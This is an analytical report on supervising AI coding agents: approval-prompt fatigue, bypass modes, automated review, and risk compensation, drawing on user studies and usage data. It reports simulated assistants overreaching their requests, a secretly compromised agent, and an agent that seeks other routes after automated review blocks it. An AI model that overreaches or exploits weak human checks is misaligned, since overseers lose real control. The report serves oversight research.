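A bypass mode is free to turn on, so its popularity is weaker evidence of how burdensome prompts are. It shows only that users think they are better off without the prompts, perhaps only slightly. Suppose a user approves every prompt without reading it, and each click takes two seconds that the user values at one cent. Two hundred prompts would cost $2 of the user's time and catch no mistakes. Turning them off would save that $2, and also the time the agent spends waiting for clicks, without letting more mistakes through. For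 someone who still reads the prompts, turning them off could be an expensive mistake.

Secretly defeating the check also leaves a false record. If a program clicked "approve" 200 times, the record would contain 200 apparent human approvals, and a company that relied on them would overestimate how much supervision its agent received. A session in bypass mode contains no such approvals, so the company at least knows it needs another safeguard. This is an argument for offering bypass mode. If a company removed it, some users would go back to reading prompts, but others would click through them or automate the clicks.

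The argument against letting users turn off attention checks is that other people may also be at risk. InsideEVs' *Tesla Receives Special Order From NHTSA Concerning Autopilot Probe* reports that NHTSA sent Tesla a special order after learning in 2023 that the company had introduced an Autopilot configuration that let drivers travel long distances without being told to apply force to the wheel. A manufacturer's setting can endanger other road users as much as a steering-wheel weight from an accessory shop. Likewise, someone who turns off an agent's prompts before giving it access to clients' files accepts a risk on the clients' behalf, probably without asking them.

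## The view that frequent prompts stop being read

On this view, supervision usually fails because users have seen so many requests that turned out not to matter that they pay little attention to the next one. A user who leaves every prompt switched on and means to answer each one honestly can still approve a harmful action this way, without wanting to cheat or take more risk than before. Psychologists had described most of this problem long before there were AI agents to supervise.

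### Habituation, vigilance and rare targets

In 1887, the American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham sounded a tuning fork near a spider's web. At first the spider dropped from the web on a thread, but after enough repetitions it stayed where it was. *Habituation to pain*, a review of later research, dates the first research description of habituation to that year. It quotes a 2009 definition that excludes responses that weaken only because the senses or muscles are tired. The spider was still able to hear the fork and to drop, but it had learned that the sound did not matter.

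Habituation develops faster when a signal is frequent or weak, and it spreads to similar signals, according to a list of its standard features in *Learning in Plants*. The response comes back after a long break or a strong new stimulus. Approval prompts seem likely to cause habituation because they are frequent, mild and similar to one another. A request to delete a database appears in the same box as a hundred requests to list the files in a folder. The prompts also resemble the cookie notices that people have dismissed for years, so some users may be partly habituated before they see their first approval prompt.

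Research on vigilance began in 1943, when the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They reported fewer of the jumps as time went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people struggled to avoid mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. A break can help. In one later experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, watchers responded more and more slowly over 40 to 50 minutes but improved after an interruption.

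Mackworth's clock resembles watch mode more than an approval prompt. Each jump passed in a moment whether or not anyone saw it, and an agent in watch mode likewise carries on if its supervisor looks at the screen without noticing a mistake. A prompt stops the agent until the user responds, so the user can't miss that there is a decision to make, but can still overlook what the decision is about.

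People also miss more targets when targets are rare, apart from any effect of how long they have been looking. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated images of luggage for targets. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer. Psychologists disagree about the cause. One explanation is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and start giving that answer too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead blame drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for either rare or common targets.

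Some of these misses may not be lapses of attention at all. *Beyond detection rate* makes the case for separating two things that a catch rate mixes together: how well a person can tell targets from other things, and how readily they report one. Signal detection theory does this with a simple model. Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, *x*. For safe requests, *x* follows a bell curve centred on 0, and for dangerous ones it follows a bell curve centred on *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses whenever *x* exceeds a threshold *t*. If a share *p* of requests is dangerous, and a missed danger costs as much as a needless refusal, the best threshold is

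*t* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*

With *d* at 2 and half of the requests dangerous, the best threshold is 1, and the reviewer catches 84% of the dangerous requests while refusing 16% of the safe ones. If only one request in 100 is dangerous, the best threshold rises to 3.3 and the reviewer catches only 10% of the dangerous requests, even though they can tell dangerous from safe as well as before. Missing a dangerous request normally does much more harm than refusing a safe one. If it does 100 times as much harm, the best threshold goes back to about 1, but the reviewer then refuses about one safe request in six, and few users would put up with stopping an agent that often.

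### Browser security warnings

Web browsers have shown people far more repeated warnings than AI agents have. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a field study of 25.4 million browser warnings. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) reports that Google Chrome users in the study clicked through 70.2% of warnings about SSL, the encryption that protects a connection to a website. It also cites a 2020 review in which attention to a warning declined after only two or three exposures.

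The 70% figure alone makes people look more indifferent to warnings than they are. In Akhawe and Felt's study, users clicked through only about a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, and a smaller share of the malware and phishing warnings in both browsers. Clicking through can also be the right decision, since many SSL warnings concern a harmless site with a badly configured certificate. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) conclude from this study that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. They also cite earlier evidence that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Habituation could spread this way from one kind of dialog to another.

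### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence about agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, in the same article as its figures on allow rules. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose, not on their own code or on real projects. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

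The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Automated review, in which a model judges each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that automated review blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that automated review had allowed. The table's other two cells follow from these numbers.

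| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The share that automated review blocked stayed about the same throughout.

Habituation and the vigilance decrement would both predict the fall from 17% to 5%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to insert it. If the choice was not random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

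About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in the session. If all testers had refused it at the early group's rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline within sessions therefore accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, and the rest must be due to something that was present from the start.

Testers may have approved the dangerous command out of habit, since people who use coding agents may have answered thousands of prompts before the study. Its rarity may also have contributed, because they had no reason to expect such a command. The artificial setting may have made them less careful too, as they had no files of their own to lose and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Someone who approves a destructive command on a disposable machine might well refuse it on their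 own laptop. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, in which case the catch rate in real use would be even lower than in the study.

Because each person received only one planted command, the experiment also can't distinguish between everyone catching about one danger in seven and a seventh of people catching nearly all of them. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the result could reflect either poor judgement or a high threshold for refusing.

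Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, as it did with its figures on allow rules, but the gap is too large for moderate flaws in the design to explain. Willison (2026) questions some of the company's other safety claims but accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely.

### When people expect danger

People do much better when they are looking for threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players made 409,000 decisions, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of theirs.

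Much of the gap between the two groups probably comes from expectation. The game warned its players about threats, which then appeared in about a third of the prompts. The groups also faced different commands, and people who choose to play a game about agent security probably know more about it than most. As the threshold model predicts, the players' caution also led them to block harmless commands. They blocked one that clears out a project's old build files 45% of the time, and refusing that often in ordinary work would make an agent close to useless.

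Players still missed a third of all threats, because many did not look like threats. The command they missed most often, at 64.7%, was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The script was visible in the agent's log just above the prompt, but most players evidently did not read it or did not understand it. Zhong and colleagues describe the same difficulty in real incidents, where a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but approving it allows anything the script contains.

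Hossain and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from missing information. In one example, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%, but they took a median of 39 seconds per decision instead of 16. A fourth group, who saw the same facts combined into a statement of the action's consequences, approved 24.2%, though the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance. The volunteers knew that their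 job was to judge requests and had only 12 to get through, so many of their mistakes had little to do with fatigue.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's usage data appear to agree with its experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex. Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of single actions.

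A high approval rate does not prove inattention, however, because most prompts deserve approval, as in the snapshot of Codex use. Let *h* be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, *c* the share of those that the user does refuse, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway. The approval rate is then

1 − *f* − *h*(*c* − *f*)

If *h* is 1% and *f* is 2.5%, a user who catches 90% of bad requests approves 96.6% of all requests, and one who catches 10% approves 97.4%. Both figures round to 97%. Anthropic's planted command was more informative, because everyone should have refused it.

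The higher rejection rate for plans is better evidence, because it shows that users don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them. Users see far fewer plans than single actions, so they have less chance to get used to approving them. But even a perfectly attentive user would probably reject a larger share of plans than of actions. A plan contains many choices, any of which the user might want to change, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a revision before the work begins. Once the user has agreed to a plan, most of the actions that follow from it should be acceptable.

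Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, provides evidence that people can approve prompts by choice. Yan asked people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of this overreach, but the rate ranged from 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight to 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling. They also approved 94% of the actions that their task required.

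People who were clicking without reading would have approved the phone call and the public post about equally often. Many participants probably thought the call was a good idea, even though nobody had asked for it. Yan's sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests were overreach, so the study is weak evidence of what the same people would do after months of harmless prompts.

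### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since habituated people may not notice the change. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

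About 77% of respondents also said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A user who did this could skim routine requests without much danger. However, most of Anthropic's testers approved a planted command that was both dangerous and unexpected, which is a reason to doubt these claims. The two groups were different people, though, and the respondents were describing their own work, where they have more to lose.

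Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only have been tired or facing a deadline. A permission system that learned from such approvals would start allowing actions the user had never really considered.

Developers who carefully review the code that agents write may still approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others. This may be because developers can still inspect code after the agent has finished, whereas a prompt interrupts them in the middle of something else.

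Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The result suggests that publicising accidents would not be enough to get prompts read, though it does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

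The results were worse in a much smaller sample, the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026). Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

People may scrutinize work less after agents arrive for reasons unrelated to the agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents began contributing to their projects. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers on projects without agent activity, so something else was probably responsible. Awan studied code review rather than approval prompts, which interrupt people far more often, but researchers studying prompts could also blame the wrong cause if they had no such comparison group.

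### Checking without finding the fault

People can also miss an agent's mistakes while actively checking its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in another two. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing.

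Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so few of the failures came from skipping extra checks, but often they chose the wrong check. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but failed to recognise it. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the failed tasks for which they gave a rating.

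None of the bodily signals reliably identified who was supervising well. Heart rate and breathing did not differ between the defects people fixed and those they missed. Some eye movements differed across the whole group, but the pattern did not persist when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same person's successes and failures. Time was more informative, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

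The people who found the defects also spent more of that time not typing, 62% compared with 43% for those who missed them, probably because they were reading and thinking. A watch mode that relied on typing would therefore have been more likely to interrupt them than the people who missed the defects.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single success restores misplaced trust, occasional obvious mistakes will do little to keep users vigilant. But only six people were in the second group, and the overall fix rate was almost the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%), so the effect may not be real.

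Feedback may have worked better. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks tested the right thing, though they did not check more often. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Operator's watch mode required the user to follow the agent's work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this on websites designed to manipulate them. The sites used 16 tricks, such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden terms. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others by watching a recording they could pause or skip.

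Participants avoided ten of the tricks more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, four equally often, and two less often. The share who avoided the pre-ticked boxes, for example, rose from 33% to 80%. Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution, since participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. Operator itself may also have contributed, because the researchers had chosen it as the agent best at avoiding such tricks.

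Participants also saw less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and sometimes missed an action as a result. The agent's choices determined what these people looked at, even though they were watching as the check required.

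When Operator asked for confirmation, however, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the request before they let the agent continue. The sessions were short, these requests were infrequent, and most people care about purchases. The result may not apply to a developer who gets hundreds of prompts a day, most of them for routine commands.

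## Whether users hand agents more risk when safeguards are present

Risk compensation concerns which tasks, accounts and sums of money users hand over to an agent. They decide this before they see any approval prompts, so a user who approves prompts without reading them may have given the agent no more to do than before. To test for risk compensation, a researcher would add or remove a safeguard, keeping the same users and the same agent, and measure what the users delegate. Handing over riskier work with the safeguard would be risk compensation if the agent itself had become no more reliable.

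Nobody seems to have published a study of whether users hand AI agents more risk when safeguards are present. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a position paper on multi-agent systems, raises a related question about software that automatically undoes an agent's mistakes. If mistakes are easy to undo, an agent might do less to avoid them, and someone other than the developer who gains from this shortcut may pay for the repairs. The paper describes the link between undoing and permissions as largely unexamined. The nearest evidence comes from usage records, where users chose their own safeguards, and from experiments that assigned a safeguard but gave people little choice about what to delegate.

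### Experienced users and full auto-approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions used it in more than 40% of sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

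The rise in auto-approval is a poor test of risk compensation. The theory predicts that people take more risk when they gain protection, whereas turning on auto-approval removes a safeguard. Users' behavior would still be relevant if they then kept their riskier work away from the agent, but the study does not link approval settings to the riskiness of the tasks. Anthropic did score the risk of individual actions, but only for outside developers' agents, whose actions it could not connect into sessions. Even a direct comparison of agents with and without safeguards would face the problem Cohen and Einav had in studying seat belts, since people probably add safeguards where they see danger.

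Selection probably explains part of the rise. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so a user with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that much may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may also have needed a while to find the setting they wanted.

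Justified trust probably explains another part, since it is reasonable to supervise a better agent less closely. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that users adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. One of their participants gave a reason unrelated to trust or safety, saying that people who don't use AI tools will fall behind those who do.

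Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as experienced users switching from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an auto-approved turn can contain many more actions than one that stops for prompts, which gives users more occasions to interrupt. Users also interrupted mostly to get the work done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% does not measure how much harm they prevented.

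The longest turns also got longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may also have contributed. Any of these could lead people to delegate more without a new safeguard, so a before-and-after comparison that ignored them would attribute too much of the change to the safeguard.

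### Longer runs and more code after automated review

Automated review is a better place to look for risk compensation. It adds protection for people who had been using bypass mode, and for everyone else it replaces prompts with a check they may trust more. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted automated review submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase).

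The ninefold increase could occur without users delegating any more work. Suppose a job takes an agent 90 minutes, and eight prompts divide it into nine ten-minute stretches. Without the prompts, the agent runs the same commands in one 90-minute stretch, so the time between interruptions rises ninefold.

The extra pull requests are better evidence of productivity, since an agent that doesn't have to wait for clicks should finish more work. But users chose whether to adopt automated review, and the enthusiasts who did may already have been producing more code. More code probably also means more chances for something to go wrong. We can't tell from the figure whether the additional work was riskier than the rest, and a pull request is fairly safe to delegate because a colleague can still reject it.

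The customers Vorwerck interviewed come closer to describing compensation. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, often runs three or four sessions at once. He left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and says only automated review makes this possible, because his company considered it too dangerous to skip permission checks altogether. The safeguard led him to delegate work that he would otherwise have kept or never started. In the offset model, this is the same response as a belted driver speeding up. Delegating more work is also the main reason to buy the product, and Zhou is better off for it even if some of the safety gain disappears.

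The same customers kept some of their riskiest work under manual control. Zhou switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, checks each action himself when a session touches live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured automated review not to approve messages to other people. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found similar preferences among 20 students using a general-purpose agent. They gave it wide autonomy on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible or visible to others. If most users behaved like this, automated review would increase the amount of work they delegate much more than the average risk of that work. However, Anthropic chose the customers it interviewed for an article promoting the feature, and such articles rarely include unusually careless users.

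Gusto's experience also shows that automated review can be visible to users. By the team's count, about one session in ten included a refusal, so its engineers were regularly reminded that something was checking the agent. That meets Hedlund's first condition for risk compensation, that people notice the measure.

### How far harmful attempts would have to rise

A simple calculation shows how much compensation it would take to cancel the benefit of automated review. Let *N* be the number of harmful actions that agents attempt, *c* the catch rate, and *L* the average loss from each one that gets through. Then

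harm = *N* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

In the experiment, 1,053 testers missed 910 dangerous commands, and automated review missed 116 of the same ones. If *N* and *L* stay the same, switching from manual approval to automated review cuts harm by 87%. Harm returns to its old level only if *N* rises about 7.8-fold (910/116).

| Harmful attempts, relative to before | Harm, relative to manual approval | Offset |
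|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13% | 0% |
| 1.25 times | 16% | 4% |
| 2 times | 25% | 15% |
| 4 times | 51% | 44% |
| 7.8 times | 100% | 100% |
| 9 times | 115% | 117% |

If harmful attempts grew by 25%, as pull requests did, risk compensation would offset only 4% of the benefit. Most of the benefit would remain even if harmful attempts doubled.

That margin depends heavily on the testers, who had no files of their own to lose. If real users catch half of the harmful actions instead of 13.6%, the break-even point falls to a 4.5-fold rise in attempts, and if they catch 80%, it falls to 1.8-fold. For someone who had been using bypass mode, which catches nothing, the break-even point is higher, at about ninefold.

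The loss per failure can also change, and this may be the more realistic danger. *N* × *L* has to rise 7.8-fold, so tripling both the number of harmful attempts and the average loss from each would be enough. A single decision could also be enough, such as moving an agent from a test database that would cost $1,000 to rebuild to a live one that would cost $10,000. The expected harm would then go up even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

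The ninefold increase in time between interruptions is just above the break-even point, but it doesn't show that automated review has made matters slightly worse, because it doesn't measure the number of harmful attempts. As in the 90-minute job, the time between interruptions can grow while the number of attempts stays the same. A user who runs four agents at once may also have four times as many harmful attempts without any one agent going longer between interruptions. The type of work matters too, since seven hours of overnight experiments may involve fewer dangerous commands than ten minutes on a live database.

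Counting attempts would also be somewhat complicated. When automated review blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for another way to proceed, and it returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An analyst would therefore have to separate the agent's retries after a block from attempts that arise because the user delegated more.

Anthropic has one measure that reflects both the catch rate and what people delegate in real work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This makes a very large offset from riskier delegation less likely, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions and don't measure how much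 harm each user suffered. If people with automated review had 2.6 times as many flagged sessions each, the advantage would disappear. Users also chose their own mode, so riskier projects may have been more common in one of them.

### The experiment with user-written rules

Yan's August 2026 experiment with a simulated assistant did assign safeguards. Its 113 participants were divided into three groups, which all supervised the same 18 actions. In one group, 34 people had to decide on every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the user's request.

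The third group began by setting standing rules. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), participants chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act. The assistant followed these rules throughout the day.

| | Decided on every action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
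| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

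Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically under the rules. Participants approved the other 133 by hand. Of the 140 rules, 114 were instructions to ask first, so the people who wrote them still faced most of the decisions that people without rules did, and they decided more permissively.

One possible explanation is that writing rules made people feel protected, so they relaxed. Yan's data give this little support. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between groups, and Yan concludes that feeling in control did not mean having stronger protection. If feeling in control had caused the rule-writers' extra approvals, they should have felt it more than the other groups did. But this test is weak because the groups were small and ratings were high in all three, which left little room for one group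 to score higher. Yan also asked about control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system, but not about safety, and a person can feel in control of an assistant without feeling safe using it.

Rule-writers saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, so those who had banned a kind of action never got the chance to refuse it. This probably raised the 66.8% approval rate, but it can't account for the whole result, because 60% of the overreach went ahead in this group when automatic decisions are included, compared with 40% among people who decided on everything. The smaller number of prompts is also an unlikely cause, because the automated review group had even fewer and approved less.

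Recruitment is a more serious concern. Yan assigned the first participants at random, then added 19 people to the rules group alone because it was too small. The gap was 25 points without the added people, so they did not create the result. But the original sample had only 16 rule-writers, compared with 34 and 44 people in the other groups. If each design was equally likely, chance would very rarely produce so few. Some people may have quit at the extra step of writing rules, and those who continued may have been more agreeable than average.

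Choosing "ask me first" may also feel like dealing with the danger, so that the later prompt seems a formality. The sense of protection would then come from having made a decision rather than from trusting a safeguard. Some participants did become more permissive after choosing it. In 56 cases, they had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular overreaching action, then wrote a rule under which it would ask. They later approved 24 of those actions. Yan says the study cannot identify why people changed their minds.

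Whatever the cause, the extra approvals are not risk compensation in the strict sense. All participants had the same assistant and the same 18 actions, so nobody could respond to a safeguard by handing over a bigger job. Only 10 of the 140 rules participants wrote let the assistant act alone, and this is the closest available measure of delegation. Developers seem much more willing to write such rules, since almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. But they had real work to finish and, in many cases, months of experience with the agent.

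### Felt control, trust and delegation in other experiments

The best randomised evidence that feeling in control leads people to take risks comes from research on privacy. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein describe three experiments with students and connect the results to the Peltzman effect. In the first, 132 students answered questions for what they believed would be a new campus networking site. The researchers told one group that the site would publish all profiles, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group had less control over publication and less exposure, yet answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

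In the third experiment, 134 students answered questions about matters such as stealing and drug use. Some had to tick a box to let the researchers publish their answers, while others gave permission simply by answering. Students with the box disclosed more. Every student who got a single box for all the answers ticked it. Those who could also choose whether to publish their sex, age and country of birth agreed to publish all three, which made them much easier to identify.

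An approval prompt offers similar control. It lets a user decide whether an email goes out but not what the recipient does with it, just as the box let students control publication but not what readers did afterwards. Still, reassurance was probably not the main cause of the students' behaviour. When Brandimarte and colleagues accounted for how worried students said they were about privacy, the effect of explicit control shrank by only an eighth to a quarter. Students' suspicion may also explain the first experiment's result, since publishing profiles by lottery is odd.

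Risk compensation would occur with AI agents only if a safeguard made users feel safer and that feeling led them to delegate more. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the first step. In the study, 303 people did tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. The platform had three levels of warning. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, and one participant said an alert "improved my overall sense of safety." Only 8.6% of participants noticed the attack.

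General, one-time warnings did little to help people notice attacks. Alerts that interrupted the work made people more aware of danger, but they often didn't know what the danger was. In the two versions with stronger warnings, more than 90% of people who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. So a safeguard may reassure people until they see it catch something, and then alarm them. However, Li and colleagues chose the tasks, so participants who trusted the agent more could not delegate more to it.

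Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) provide evidence on the second step in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*. They asked 56 people at a technical university in Milan to judge an AI's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust and said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar future task, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. Participants were much more willing to delegate when their trust was above their own average. But at the highest level of trust, they still chose to check the result in 37 of 64 cases.

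Users also became more willing to delegate with experience alone. At the same level of trust, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task, which is another reason not to attribute every increase in delegation to a safeguard.

Some participants also saw an editable diagram of the events in the video, which gave them something to inspect besides the AI's answer. They were far more inclined to delegate than those who saw only text. Risk compensation predicts that an aid to oversight will increase delegation, but delegating more would also be reasonable if the diagram made errors easier to find. The estimate is extremely imprecise, the groups were small, and participants only stated what they would do.

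Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, observed 50 students deciding whether to delegate to an AI assistant as they worked through 16 tasks in a website management system, such as viewing, editing and deleting posts. The students showed no significant tendency to do the deletions themselves, although deletions are harder to undo than the other tasks. If users pay so little attention to risk when they decide what to delegate, a safeguard can't make them much less cautious, so there may be little risk compensation to find. But the posts were made up, so the students had no reason to be cautious, and they might treat their own files differently.

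### The missing trial

A decisive trial would let people use an agent for their own work over several months and vary what they know about its safeguards. Every participant's agent would have automated review running in the background, so everyone would have the same protection and nobody would have to hear a false promise of safety. A random half would learn about the review at the start and see a notice whenever it blocked something. The other half would know only that the agent's safety features might differ between participants. If the informed group delegated riskier work, the cause would have to be what they knew.

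The trial should also assign approval prompts at random, separately from the information about automated review. Prompts may encourage users to delegate by making them feel safer and discourage them by being a nuisance, and these effects could cancel out. Telling users about a background reviewer reassures them without creating any work, so comparing informed and uninformed users would isolate the effect of feeling safer. Comparing users with and without prompts would show the net effect of prompts, which a company needs to know before it changes the default.

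The agent would have to run on the same model throughout. If it improved halfway, users might delegate more because they had good reason to trust it.

The main outcome should be what users hand over, recorded at the time: the accounts they connect, the spending limits they set and the tasks they assign. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording how much control a user transfers, how the user checks the work afterwards and when the user takes control back. The transfer matters most for risk compensation. Checking should be a separate outcome, because a user can delegate more and still read every prompt.

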